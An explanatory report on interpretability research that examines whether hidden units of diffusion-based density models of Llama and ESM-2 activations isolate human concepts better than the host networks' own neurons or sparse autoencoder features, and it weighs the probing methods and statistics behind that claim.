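# Why the units of a density model may separate concepts better than a network's own neurons

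## What does it mean for a unit to stand for one concept?

Neural networks turn their inputs into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A density model of activations is a second neural network that learns which activations a first network, the host, tends to produce. It trains only on samples of those activations, without labels or text. Yet two papers report that single components of such a model often predict a human concept better than single components of the host do. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two Llama language models. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) reports it for the protein model ESM-2, most clearly for discrete biological annotations.

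The result is surprising because the density model learns about concepts such as baseball or zinc fingers only from the host's activations, yet its units seem to separate concepts better than the host's own neurons do. Part of the explanation depends on what counts as separating concepts. Luo and colleagues write that the model's neurons "isolate concepts into individual units", but readers could easily take this phrase to mean more than the test can show.

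### Activations, units and concepts

A language model splits the sentence "The pitcher threw a slider in the ninth inning" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, with 4,096 numbers in the larger Llama model. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the stream as a kind of shared memory. Attention layers move information between tokens, so by the middle of the network the vector at "slider" can reflect the earlier word "pitcher" and so represent the slider as a pitch rather than a small hamburger. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

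Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number separately through a nonlinear function, and projects the results back into the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. A "unit" is any single number that a researcher can read out, whether a neuron, one coordinate of the residual stream, or a hidden unit of the density model, which Luo and colleagues call a meta-neuron.

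In this report, a concept is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being about baseball, being in French or being Python code. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines "feature" in nearly these terms. Others use "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, whether or not it has a name. The two need not match. For example, one neuron in that paper fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other grammatical roles, and grammar has no standard name for that set.

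A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that responds to "factors" in the phrase "prime factors" and also to many word sequences unrelated to arithmetic.

### Why neurons mix concepts

The standard explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in very small networks. They start from the idea that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature *i* has direction W_i and is present with strength x_i, the activation is the sum

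h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than *d* features must let some of their directions overlap. If every direction has length 1 and a later layer measures feature *i* by taking the dot product of W_i with h, the result is x_i plus a stray contribution x_j(W_i·W_j) from every other feature *j* that is present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out small stray values.

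The simplest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features are present most of the time, the network gives each of the two most important ones its own perpendicular axis and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. With five features and only two axes, at least one axis must help represent several features.

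Gurnee and colleagues later found the same arrangement in working language models. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many unrelated things. Because those unrelated triggers differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team tested, even though no single neuron in the layer stands for it.

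Crowding is only one cause of mixed units. A network with fewer features than dimensions could still place them at an angle to its axes, so that every coordinate blends several of them. Whether this is likely depends on whether the axes are special, which is the distinction Elhage and colleagues draw between privileged and non-privileged bases. Suppose an engineer rotates every vector in the residual stream, including what the layers write to it, and applies the opposite rotation to all the weights that read from it. The changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate now contains a different blend. Since the model works equally well under any rotation, there is no reason to expect coordinate 769 to stand for anything.

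A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on the axes on which the function acts, so those axes are called privileged. ReLU can keep or remove a feature that lies along one of them without affecting features along the others, which creates some incentive during training to align features with neurons. The many polysemantic neurons show that this incentive doesn't guarantee alignment.

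Like the host network's MLP neurons, a density model's meta-neurons pass through a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, so their basis is privileged. The raw coordinates of the residual stream lack this advantage, so it is unsurprising when meta-neurons outperform them. The host's MLP neurons are the fairer baseline, and in Luo and colleagues' comparison they were also the strongest one.

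### The sparse autoencoder as a yardstick

The usual remedy for mixed neurons is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder maps the activation to thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own direction and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to keep this sum close to the original activation while using few nonzero numbers, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry will then stand for one concept. They describe an SAE by its width, the number of entries, and its L0, the average number of nonzero entries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used widths from about 16,000 to a million.

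Both studies of density models compare their units with SAE features, which is reasonable because SAEs are designed to produce clean units. But Hinjos and Urcelay list several known faults in SAEs: the reconstruction error has structure of its own, a broad feature can split into narrow ones or lose some of its cases to them, the size of the dictionary determines how fine the features are, and retraining with a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE-based classifiers to a toolkit of ordinary ones slightly lowered performance across 113 tasks under standard conditions. When a unit outscores an SAE feature, it does something that simpler methods often do too.

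### Probes and what they score

To test whether a unit predicts a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a human label from activations. A dense probe uses all the units of a representation, while a single-unit probe uses only one. To build a single-unit probe, researchers shortlist the units whose values differ most between examples with and without the concept, fit a classifier to each, keep the one that does best on validation data, and score it on held-out test examples.

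The score in both studies is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With only one input, a logistic classifier can only keep or reverse the order of the unit's values. The AUC of a single-unit probe therefore depends only on how the unit itself ranks the examples, which makes it a cleaner measurement than most probing results. A dense probe can combine thousands of weak signals, so its score shows only that the information is somewhere in the representation.

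A high dense score next to a low single-unit score suggests that several units share the concept, but it does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a concept such as "living female soccer player" might be the conjunction of three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. No single neuron would predict the whole concept well, even though each of the three stands for only one concept.

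### Isolation and selectivity

The word "monosemantic" covers two properties: isolation, which means that one unit is enough to predict the concept, and selectivity, which means that the unit responds only to that concept. Researchers use single-unit probes to search for a unit that predicts a given concept, so these probes measure isolation. To establish selectivity, a researcher would have to start from the unit and examine everything that activates it.

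Suppose a unit takes equally high values on the names of baseball players and chess players, and near zero on everything else. Its score as a baseball detector depends on the negative examples. It separates baseball players perfectly from footballers and hockey players, which gives an AUC of 1. If a share *q* of the negatives are chess players, the AUC falls to 1 − *q*/2, because the unit ranks chess players above or below baseball players at random.

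| Negative examples | Share about chess | AUC for baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Players of other team sports | 0 | 1.00 |
| General text with a little chess in it | 1% | 0.995 |
| Half chess players, half other athletes | 50% | 0.75 |
| Chess players only | 100% | 0.50 |

Comparing baseball examples with random text would barely reveal that a unit also fires on chess, because chess is rare in random text. Even if every chess example activated the unit more strongly than every baseball example, the AUC would still be 0.99 if chess made up 1% of the random text.

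Luo and colleagues describe a real baseball meta-neuron with that same score, 0.99. Its task comes from the collection of Kantamneni and colleagues, where the prompts for such sports tasks are athletes' names. In the basketball version, Jimmy Butler is a positive example and Steve Balboni, a baseball player, is a negative one. If the baseball version is built the same way, the score means that the unit separates baseball players from other athletes, who probably don't include chess players. Luo and colleagues also ran a million tokens of web text through the model and printed the three passages that activated the unit most. All three are about baseball. Nothing suggests that the unit also responds to chess, but three passages are too few to rule it out.

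Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem. They searched for neurons that fire on a compound such as "prime factors" but not when either word is paired with a different one, and they found many that looked almost perfect. On a wider body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Lists of top examples were also unreliable. When the team tested one neuron on 10 billion tokens of text instead of 300 million, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Another neuron had looked like a hockey detector, but when they averaged its response to every token in the vocabulary, it appeared to be about Canada.

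Carefully chosen negatives help to a limited extent. Hinjos and Urcelay draw theirs from the same proteins as the positives, so a unit cannot score well just by recognising the protein. This also lowers the score of a unit that responds to a second annotation, but only if that annotation occurs in those proteins too.

Research on disentangled representations, which tries to give each underlying cause of the data (a "factor") its own variable, separated these ideas some years earlier. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a predictor for each factor *j* and record how important each unit *i* is to the prediction as a number R_ij. They define three scores. Completeness is high when a factor depends on a single unit. Disentanglement is high when a unit matters for at most one factor. Informativeness is the prediction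 error when the predictor can use all the units, which is close to what a dense probe measures.

The disentanglement of unit i is D_i = 1 − H(P_i), where P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik is factor j's share of the unit's total importance, and H is the entropy with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of factors. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's shares across units. Suppose the factors are baseball, chess, French and Python code, and a unit is equally important for baseball and chess but unimportant for the other two. Its disentanglement is 1 − log₄2, or one half. If no other unit contributes to predicting baseball, the completeness of baseball is 1, even though the unit that predicts it also predicts chess.

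Disentanglement can also be higher than completeness. Eastwood and Williams tested several models on computer-drawn teapots that varied in colour and viewing angle. With a flexible predictor, a variational autoencoder (a common kind of generative model) scored 0.86 on disentanglement and 0.75 on completeness. One reason for the lower completeness was the horizontal viewing angle. It runs in a circle, and a single variable cannot follow a circle without a jump somewhere, so the models spread the angle over several variables.

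Isolation is close to completeness but slightly weaker. If ten units each carry a copy of the baseball signal, each one satisfies isolation, but completeness drops if the predictor spreads its weight across the copies. Selectivity corresponds to disentanglement but is harder to test in practice. The teapot images had five factors, all known because the experimenters had drawn the pictures, whereas nobody has a complete list of factors for English text or proteins. Gurnee and colleagues thought their French neuron was probably monosemantic but called this extremely difficult to prove, since any random sample would miss a sufficiently rare second trigger. Hinjos and Urcelay tested their units only against curated annotations and leave what else the units encode to future work.

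## What is a density model of activations, and what are its units?

The units that scored well in both studies belong to a kind of network called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). Luo and colleagues introduced it in a February 2026 preprint, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted that year. A GLP is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into a plausible activation, much as an image generator learns to turn noise into a plausible picture.

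To do this, a GLP has to learn the joint distribution of an activation's coordinates, or how they vary together. Suppose two coordinates each range from −3 to 3 but are never high at the same time. A model fitted only to the two ranges would generate vectors with both coordinates high, which the host never produces. The joint distribution covers the coordinates of a single token's vector, because Luo and colleagues model each token's activation independently. A GLP therefore learns about context only through what the host has already encoded in that vector.

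### How a GLP learns

Luo and colleagues trained their GLPs on the same sort of data that researchers use to train SAEs. They ran FineWeb, a large collection of web text, through each Llama model and collected one billion residual-stream vectors from its middle layer. They then standardised the vectors so that each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1.

For each standardised activation x, the training program draws a vector e of Gaussian noise with the same number of coordinates, and a random number t between 0 and 1. It mixes the two:

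z = (1 − t)x + t·e.

The network receives z and t and must predict e − x, the noise minus the activation. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over coordinates. Suppose one coordinate of x is 2, the noise there is −1 and t is 0.25. Then z is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and the correct prediction is −3. With that prediction, we can recover the original value as z − t(e − x) = 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.

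The network usually cannot determine e − x exactly from z, because many different pairs of activation and noise give the same z. The squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of e − x over all those pairs, weighted by how likely each one is. Computing that average requires information about which activations are common, and how much it requires depends on t. At t = 0, z contains no noise, and the best prediction is −z because the unseen noise averages to zero. At t = 1, z contains no activation, and the best prediction is z. The network has to separate the activation from the noise only when t is between 0 and 1.

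### From noise to a new activation

As t rises from 0 to 1, z moves in a straight line from x to e, and e − x is the velocity of that movement. The trained network therefore supplies a direction of travel at every point and every noise level. To generate an activation, a program starts at t = 1 with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity:

z ← z − Δ·u(z, t),

where u is the network's prediction and Δ is the size of the step. It lowers t by Δ each time and stops at t = 0. This is called flow matching, and most descriptions treat it as a form of diffusion.

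The steps have to be small because each prediction is an average over many possible activations. A single step of size 1 from pure noise would take every sample to z − z = 0, the mean of the standardised data. Hinjos and Urcelay see almost exactly this with their protein GLPs. Samples made in one step collapse into a blob, while samples made in 1,000 steps match the spread of real activations in a two-dimensional plot.

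The same procedure can start partway, from an existing activation mixed with noise up to some level such as t = 0.5. The GLP then removes the noise, producing an activation that resembles the original but is more typical of the host. A GLP never outputs a probability. Its density is implicit in the vectors it generates and in the errors it makes when removing noise.

### Meta-neurons

A GLP has no attention layers. It is a stack of MLP blocks of the gated type that Llama uses, known as SwiGLU. The blocks pass along a vector twice as wide as the activation, and inside each block the width doubles again. The gated numbers at this widest point are the meta-neurons. If u is the vector that enters a block, meta-neuron i has the value

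mᵢ(u) = SiLU(aᵢ·u) × (bᵢ·u),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are two learned lists of weights and SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with e here the usual mathematical constant. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU: it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. If bᵢ·u is 2 and aᵢ·u is 3, the meta-neuron's value is about 5.7. If aᵢ·u is −3 instead, the value is about −0.3. The first weighted sum works as a gate on the second.

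An SAE feature usually comes from one weighted sum followed by a threshold, whereas a meta-neuron multiplies two sums. This lets a single meta-neuron respond to a conjunction, such as "female" together with "soccer player", and later blocks can build on the conjunctions formed by earlier ones. Luo and colleagues accordingly describe SAEs as shallow linear encoders and GLPs as deep nonlinear ones. But Llama's own MLP neurons also multiply two sums, so this gating alone cannot explain any advantage meta-neurons have over them.

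The number of meta-neurons follows from the width of the activation and the number of blocks.

| Host | Activation width | Width between blocks | Meta-neurons per block | Blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 24 | 196,608 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 6 | 98,304 |
| ESM-2-8M | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 24 | 30,720 |
| ESM-2-650M | 1,280 | 2,560 | 5,120 | 24 | 122,880 |

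The GLP for Llama 1B has more meta-neurons than the one for Llama 8B because it is four times as deep. For comparison, the middle layer of Llama 1B has 8,192 MLP neurons and that of Llama 8B has 14,336. A GLP models a single layer of a network but can have more parameters than the whole network. The largest GLP for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, and the main one for ESM-2-8M has 80 million, ten times as many as ESM-2-8M itself.

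Reading the meta-neurons takes one forward pass, with no step-by-step generation. The researcher adds noise to an activation, runs the GLP on it and records the gated numbers in every block. The noise is needed because the GLP trained at each value of t only on inputs with the corresponding amount of noise, so a clean activation labelled t = 0.1 would be unlike the inputs it trained on at that value. Luo and colleagues use t = 0.1 to compare meta-neurons with other units and t = 0.5 to compare GLPs of different sizes, where they found the differences were clearer.

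A meta-neuron's value changes slightly when the same activation is read again with fresh noise. The noise also obscures information in low-variance directions. At t = 0.1, z is 0.9x + 0.1e, so in a direction where the activation has variance 1, it contributes 81 times as much variance as the noise. In a direction where its variance is only 1/81, the two contribute equally. A concept that the host represents along such a direction could be hard for any meta-neuron to detect, even though a probe on the clean activation might find it.

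The baseball meta-neuron from the previous section is neuron 769 in block 0, the first of six. Only the initial widening comes before that block, so the unit probably computes little more than the product of two weighted sums of the noised activation. So at least one very clean detector does not depend on the network's depth.

### How closely the model fits

If a GLP is to reveal how the host's activations are organised, it first has to model them accurately. Both teams measure this with the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations:

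FD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how each pair of coordinates varies together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 when the means and covariances match. Luo and colleagues report a distance of 0.55 for the GLP trained on the middle layer of Llama 1B. A version trained on all 16 layers scored 0.66 on that layer, so covering the whole network made the model slightly less accurate there.

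These distances are hard to interpret alone because they depend on the width and scale of the activations. The best protein GLPs score 2.58 on ESM-2-8M and 1,227 on ESM-2-650M, but the second is not hundreds of times worse. Hinjos and Urcelay therefore divide each distance by a floor, the distance between two separate samples of real activations, which is above zero only because the samples are finite. On this scale the two models score 2.4 and 3.9, so the generated activations are still clearly further from real ones than real ones are from each other. More training data would probably help, since the 24-block model for ESM-2-8M improved from 4.1 to 2.4 with five times as many activations.

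A perfect Fréchet distance of 0 doesn't show that two distributions are the same, because the distance compares only their means and covariances. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for French text and −1 for everything else, with the two equally common. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so its Fréchet distance from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is exactly 0, even though the Gaussian has no separate groups and most of its values lie away from both points. The distance also cannot detect long tails or rare large values. Like clusters, these are the kinds of structure one would expect from concepts that are usually absent. Both teams also plot real and generated activations along their two directions of greatest variance and find a close match. Such a plot can show clusters, but only in two directions out of hundreds or thousands.

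### What the training loss shows

The training loss takes the whole distribution into account. For GLPs on Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues fit it with a power law in the amount of computation C:

L(C) = 0.52 + A·C^−0.169,

where A is a constant. The loss approaches 0.52 as computation grows. Ten times as much computation removes about a third of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes about 60 times as much. Some floor above zero is unavoidable, because even a perfect density model cannot tell exactly which noise went into z.

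Hinjos and Urcelay find a much smaller exponent, 0.056, for ESM-2-8M. Their eight models cover only a 36-fold range of computation, which is too narrow to estimate the floor, and they treat the fit as a description of their own runs, not a law. A lower loss also does not always come with a lower Fréchet distance. With the smaller dataset, going from three blocks to six lowered the loss from 1.017 to 0.989 but did not change the Fréchet distance.

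A loss of 0.52 can be compared with two baselines. A network that always predicts zero has a loss of 2, since e and x each contribute a variance of 1. If the coordinates of x were independent standard Gaussians, the best possible loss would be π/2, or about 1.57. The GLPs do far better than that, so they must have learned that the coordinates depend on each other.

They could get a long way by learning only the covariances, however. Take a Gaussian distribution and one of its principal directions, along which the variance is λ. The error that remains at noise level t, even for a perfect network, is

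λ / ((1 − t)²λ + t²),

and averaging this over all t from 0 to 1 gives (π/2)√λ. The best possible loss is therefore π/2 times the average of √λ over all the directions. Standardising fixes the average of λ at 1, but the average of √λ falls when a few directions hold most of the variance. If one ninth of the directions had variance 9 and the rest had none, the average of √λ would be 1/3 and the best loss would be π/6, or 0.52. A plain Gaussian could thus reach the same loss as the fitted floor for Llama 1B, with no clusters or concepts in it at all.

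Real activations surely do not have that exact covariance, but the example shows that a low loss alone is not evidence of anything beyond covariance. A fairer baseline is π/2 times the average of √λ, which anyone with the activations can calculate from their covariance matrix. If a trained GLP's loss on held-out activations falls well below that baseline, the GLP must have learned structure that no Gaussian has.

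### Tests that involve the host

Another way to judge a density model is to put its output back into the host language model. When Luo and colleagues replaced real activations with versions that had passed through the GLP, the language model's next-token prediction loss rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 with an SAE's reconstructions. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 5% with the GLP and 18% with the SAE.

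This is good evidence that the GLP returns activations the host can use, which a match in covariance would not guarantee. It is weaker evidence that a GLP describes activations better than an SAE does, because the result depends on how much noise the GLP has to remove, a setting that an SAE doesn't have. With almost no noise, the GLP would return nearly the same activation and the loss would hardly rise.

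Steering provides another test of the GLP. Researchers steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, such as one that points towards positive sentiment, but a large vector can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a steered Llama 8B continues a sentence about government plans with "to build a new 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000". When the GLP cleans up the steered activations, the model instead describes a plan for a 1,000 km railway line. Luo and colleagues chose these examples for display, but they also report that the clean-up generally allows stronger steering at the same level of fluency.

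In the protein study, a GLP's loss was 0.869 on real activations and 1.743 on activations steered most strongly towards hydrophobic (water-repelling) proteins. One clean-up pass lowered the loss on the steered activations to 0.944. The GLP evidently distinguishes ordinary activations from distorted ones, but the recovery is partly circular because the same GLP is used to correct the activations and to measure the loss.

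Hinjos and Urcelay got a less favourable result from a control run without steering, in which they masked and refilled parts of each protein 30 times. With the GLP, the proteins became 1.77 standard deviations more hydrophobic than without it, whether or not they had started out hydrophobic. An exact density model should not cause such a drift when it cleans up ordinary activations, because adding noise to samples from a distribution and then removing it exactly gives samples from the same distribution. The drift may come from errors in the fit or from using only 20 denoising steps. It may also come from cleaning up masked positions, since the GLP seems to have trained on activations from intact proteins. In any of these cases, the GLP represented typical activations somewhat inaccurately in the setting where the team used it.

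### Other models of activation space

Several later projects in 2026 apply flow-based models to activations for other purposes. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to learn which activations go with a written instruction such as "Be helpful". The paper uses it to steer language models and to classify text by checking which of several descriptions lets the flow-based model reconstruct an activation most accurately. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of step-by-step movement to turn an ordinary activation into a steered one. Its network learns from how well the language model then produces the desired text, so it is not a density model in the sense used here.

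*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) predicts the average activation of a language model's answer before the model writes its first token. Because a prompt can lead to many different answers, the prediction is a distribution. The paper compares a flow model with a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network, and the two perform about equally well. The Gaussian scores slightly better on prompts like those in training (0.0669 against 0.0675, where lower is better), and the flow model scores slightly better on two other sets of prompts. Modelling more than a mean and a covariance therefore brought little benefit for these activations. This may not hold for the single-token activations a GLP learns from, because averaging over a whole answer tends to smooth out clusters and rare large values. All three projects use the whole model to steer, classify or forecast, and none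 looks for concepts in single hidden units.

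## How well does one unit predict a concept?

Luo and colleagues tested this on the middle layers of Llama 1B and Llama 8B. They searched separately among meta-neurons, SAE features, residual-stream coordinates and the host's MLP neurons for the single unit that best predicted each of 113 concepts. Meta-neurons had the highest average score on both models, and the host's MLP neurons came second.

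### The 113 tasks

The concepts come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who turned existing datasets into yes-or-no questions about a text. Some depend mostly on vocabulary, such as whether a piece of code is Python or whether a biomedical text concerns lung cancer. Others are harder, such as whether one sentence contradicts another or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

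The probes read only the activation at the last token, because the host has processed the whole text by then. A concept that the host represents at an earlier token but does not carry forward will look absent. The last token itself can also help predict the label. In the task of distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, ChatGPT's texts end more often in a full stop and human texts more often in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that scores 0.82 on this task, although it fires mainly on punctuation.

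Some of the labels are wrong, so a perfect average is impossible. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from the grammar task, and the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a unit that detected grammatical sentences perfectly would score 0.75.

### Choosing the unit

For each task, Luo and colleagues first rank the units on the training examples by

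|average value on positives − average value on negatives|

and keep the top 512. They choose the winner on validation data and score it on separate test data, because the best of 512 units on any one set of examples will owe some of its score to luck.

The ranking doesn't account for how much a unit varies. A unit whose average rises by 5 but whose values swing by 50 ranks above one whose average rises by 1 and whose values hardly vary, even though the steadier unit is the better detector. This seems to do little harm with a shortlist of 512 units. Luo and colleagues also fitted a classifier to every residual-stream coordinate and every MLP neuron, and the average scores stayed the same to two decimal places. They report no such check for meta-neurons, where 512 is about 0.5% of the units available for Llama 8B. If the shortlist leaves out good meta-neurons, the reported scores are too low.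 The method is common, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, bases its probing on the same work by Gurnee and colleagues.

### The scores

These are the average test AUCs over the 113 tasks, with meta-neurons read at noise level t = 0.1.

| Unit | Llama 1B | 95% interval | Llama 8B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
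| Host MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.84 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84–0.89 |

On Llama 8B, the best MLP neuron ranks a negative example above a positive one in 18% of pairs on average, and the best meta-neuron does so in 13%. The gap is also 5 percentage points on Llama 1B. The GLP has no such advantage with dense probes.

The intervals for meta-neurons and MLP neurons overlap slightly on both models, but that does not mean the difference is due to chance. They are bootstrap intervals, presumably made by repeatedly drawing 113 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the average score varies. On Llama 8B, both intervals are 0.05 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.013 for each average. If the two averages came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.018, and the gap would be nearly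 three times that. On Llama 1B, the gap would be two and a half standard errors.

Both kinds of unit faced the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Luo and colleagues do not report a paired test, which would remove this shared difficulty by comparing the two kinds within each task and would probably make the result look stronger.

However, the 113 tasks are not all independent. Twenty-one involve two-word phrases such as "living room" or "credit card", and others fall into groups about professions, US states or news topics. If the tasks were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the Llama 8B gap would fall to just under two standard errors on the unpaired calculation. The advantage is probably real for tasks of this sort, but its size is uncertain, and we can't tell from an average whether it comes from small gains on most tasks or large gains on a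 few.

Luo and colleagues also report that meta-neurons for Llama 1B score higher (0.84) than the MLP neurons of Llama 8B (0.82), and they suggest GLPs as an alternative to scaling up the language model. However, the gap is only about one standard error. The GLP also has 3.3 billion parameters, so the GLP and Llama 1B together are more than half the size of Llama 8B.

The SAE scores may be low because each feature covers only part of a concept, which lowers its AUC even when it responds to nothing else. Suppose an SAE feature fires on 40% of the baseball players in a task and on nobody else. The other 60% of the players tie with the negatives at zero, and a tie counts as half, so the feature's AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A meta-neuron is almost never exactly zero, so it can rank all the examples. This difference does not affect the comparison between meta-neurons and the host's MLP neurons,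 whose values are also graded.

### The host's own neurons

In this test, the language model's MLP neurons beat the SAE features by 0.09 on Llama 1B and 0.06 on Llama 8B, even though SAEs are meant to improve on those neurons. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model already separates some concepts on its own.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found something similar with a very different method. They look for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One test checks whether Llama 8B uses "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They use gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the choice of verb, keep the units that contribute most, and fix all the others at their average values. If the model still gives the right verb a higher probability than the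 wrong one, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving all the other units alone, which should remove the right verb's advantage.

About 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. This result depended partly on how the team estimated the contributions. SAE features had a modest lead with an older method, integrated gradients, but not with RelP.

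The point at which Arora and colleagues read the MLP mattered more. Circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates, after the last matrix multiplication has mixed the neurons together, were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the neurons themselves. They attribute this to the privileged basis that the nonlinearity gives the neurons. Luo and colleagues also found that neurons scored higher than residual-stream coordinates on both models, although the margin was only 0.02 on Llama 1B.

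Arora and colleagues also tested whether the model uses a particular neuron. They gave a version of Llama 8B tuned to follow instructions 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". Nobody can run exactly the same test on a meta-neuron, because it is part of the GLP, which Llama does not use to compute its answers.

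However, a circuit can be small even if its units aren't clean. If it takes 200 neurons to handle singular and plural, no single neuron does it alone. For the Dallas question, the team's program picked out 257 neurons, and the team then chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions made particular sense. The two papers also share an author, Jacob Steinhardt, so they are not fully independent.

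The Dallas circuit suggests that Luo and colleagues' neuron baseline is somewhat low. Its 23 neurons range from layer 0 to layer 31, and none is in layer 15, the only layer whose neurons Luo and colleagues tested in Llama 8B. If a neuron in layer 5 detects Texas cleanly, its output may still be in the residual stream for a meta-neuron to pick up ten layers later, but the comparison leaves out the neuron itself.

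### Larger models and noisier inputs

Luo and colleagues also tested GLPs for Llama 1B with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters, at various points in their training. The average single-unit score rose as a power law with computation and roughly linearly as the training loss fell. It had not levelled off by the end of the largest runs. If a GLP's loss predicts how well its units separate concepts, researchers could improve the units by training a better density model, without using labels.

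The trend was clearest at t = 0.5. The scores in the table come from t = 0.1, where the points are more scattered. In a direction where the activation has variance 1, the noise is slight at t = 0.1 but as strong as the signal at t = 0.5. Luo and colleagues suggest that the noisier input separates good GLPs from poor ones because the concepts in it are harder for a GLP to identify and keep.

That seems right, but it also makes the trend less surprising. The loss measures how well a GLP distinguishes activation from noise, and a probe at t = 0.5 depends on much the same ability. A small GLP could score poorly at t = 0.5 because the noise obscures a concept that its units would separate well on a cleaner input. The t = 0.1 results are the better guide to whether larger GLPs have cleaner units, and they provide weaker evidence for scaling.

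Selection was also stricter in these runs, with one candidate per block instead of a shortlist of 512, so a GLP with 24 blocks had 24 candidates and one with 3 blocks had 3. Luo and colleagues write that they "anchor at the last checkpoint", which seems to mean that they chose the candidates from the fully trained GLP and then traced those units back through training. If so, some of the rise within each run comes from the selection, because a unit that scores best at the end of training would usually have scored lower earlier, even if other units were just as good at the time. The comparison between fully trained GLPs of different sizes doesn't have this problem.

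### Where the best units are, and what activates them

In the six-block GLP for Llama 8B, the best unit for a task was most often in the middle blocks. Luo and colleagues note that image diffusion models also have their most meaningful features in their middle layers. The blocks are all the same size, so if position made no difference, each would have the best unit for about 19 of the 113 tasks. The concentration in the middle suggests that several layers of nonlinear processing help separate concepts. It is harder to tell how much they help, because counting the best units doesn't measure how much better they were than the others.

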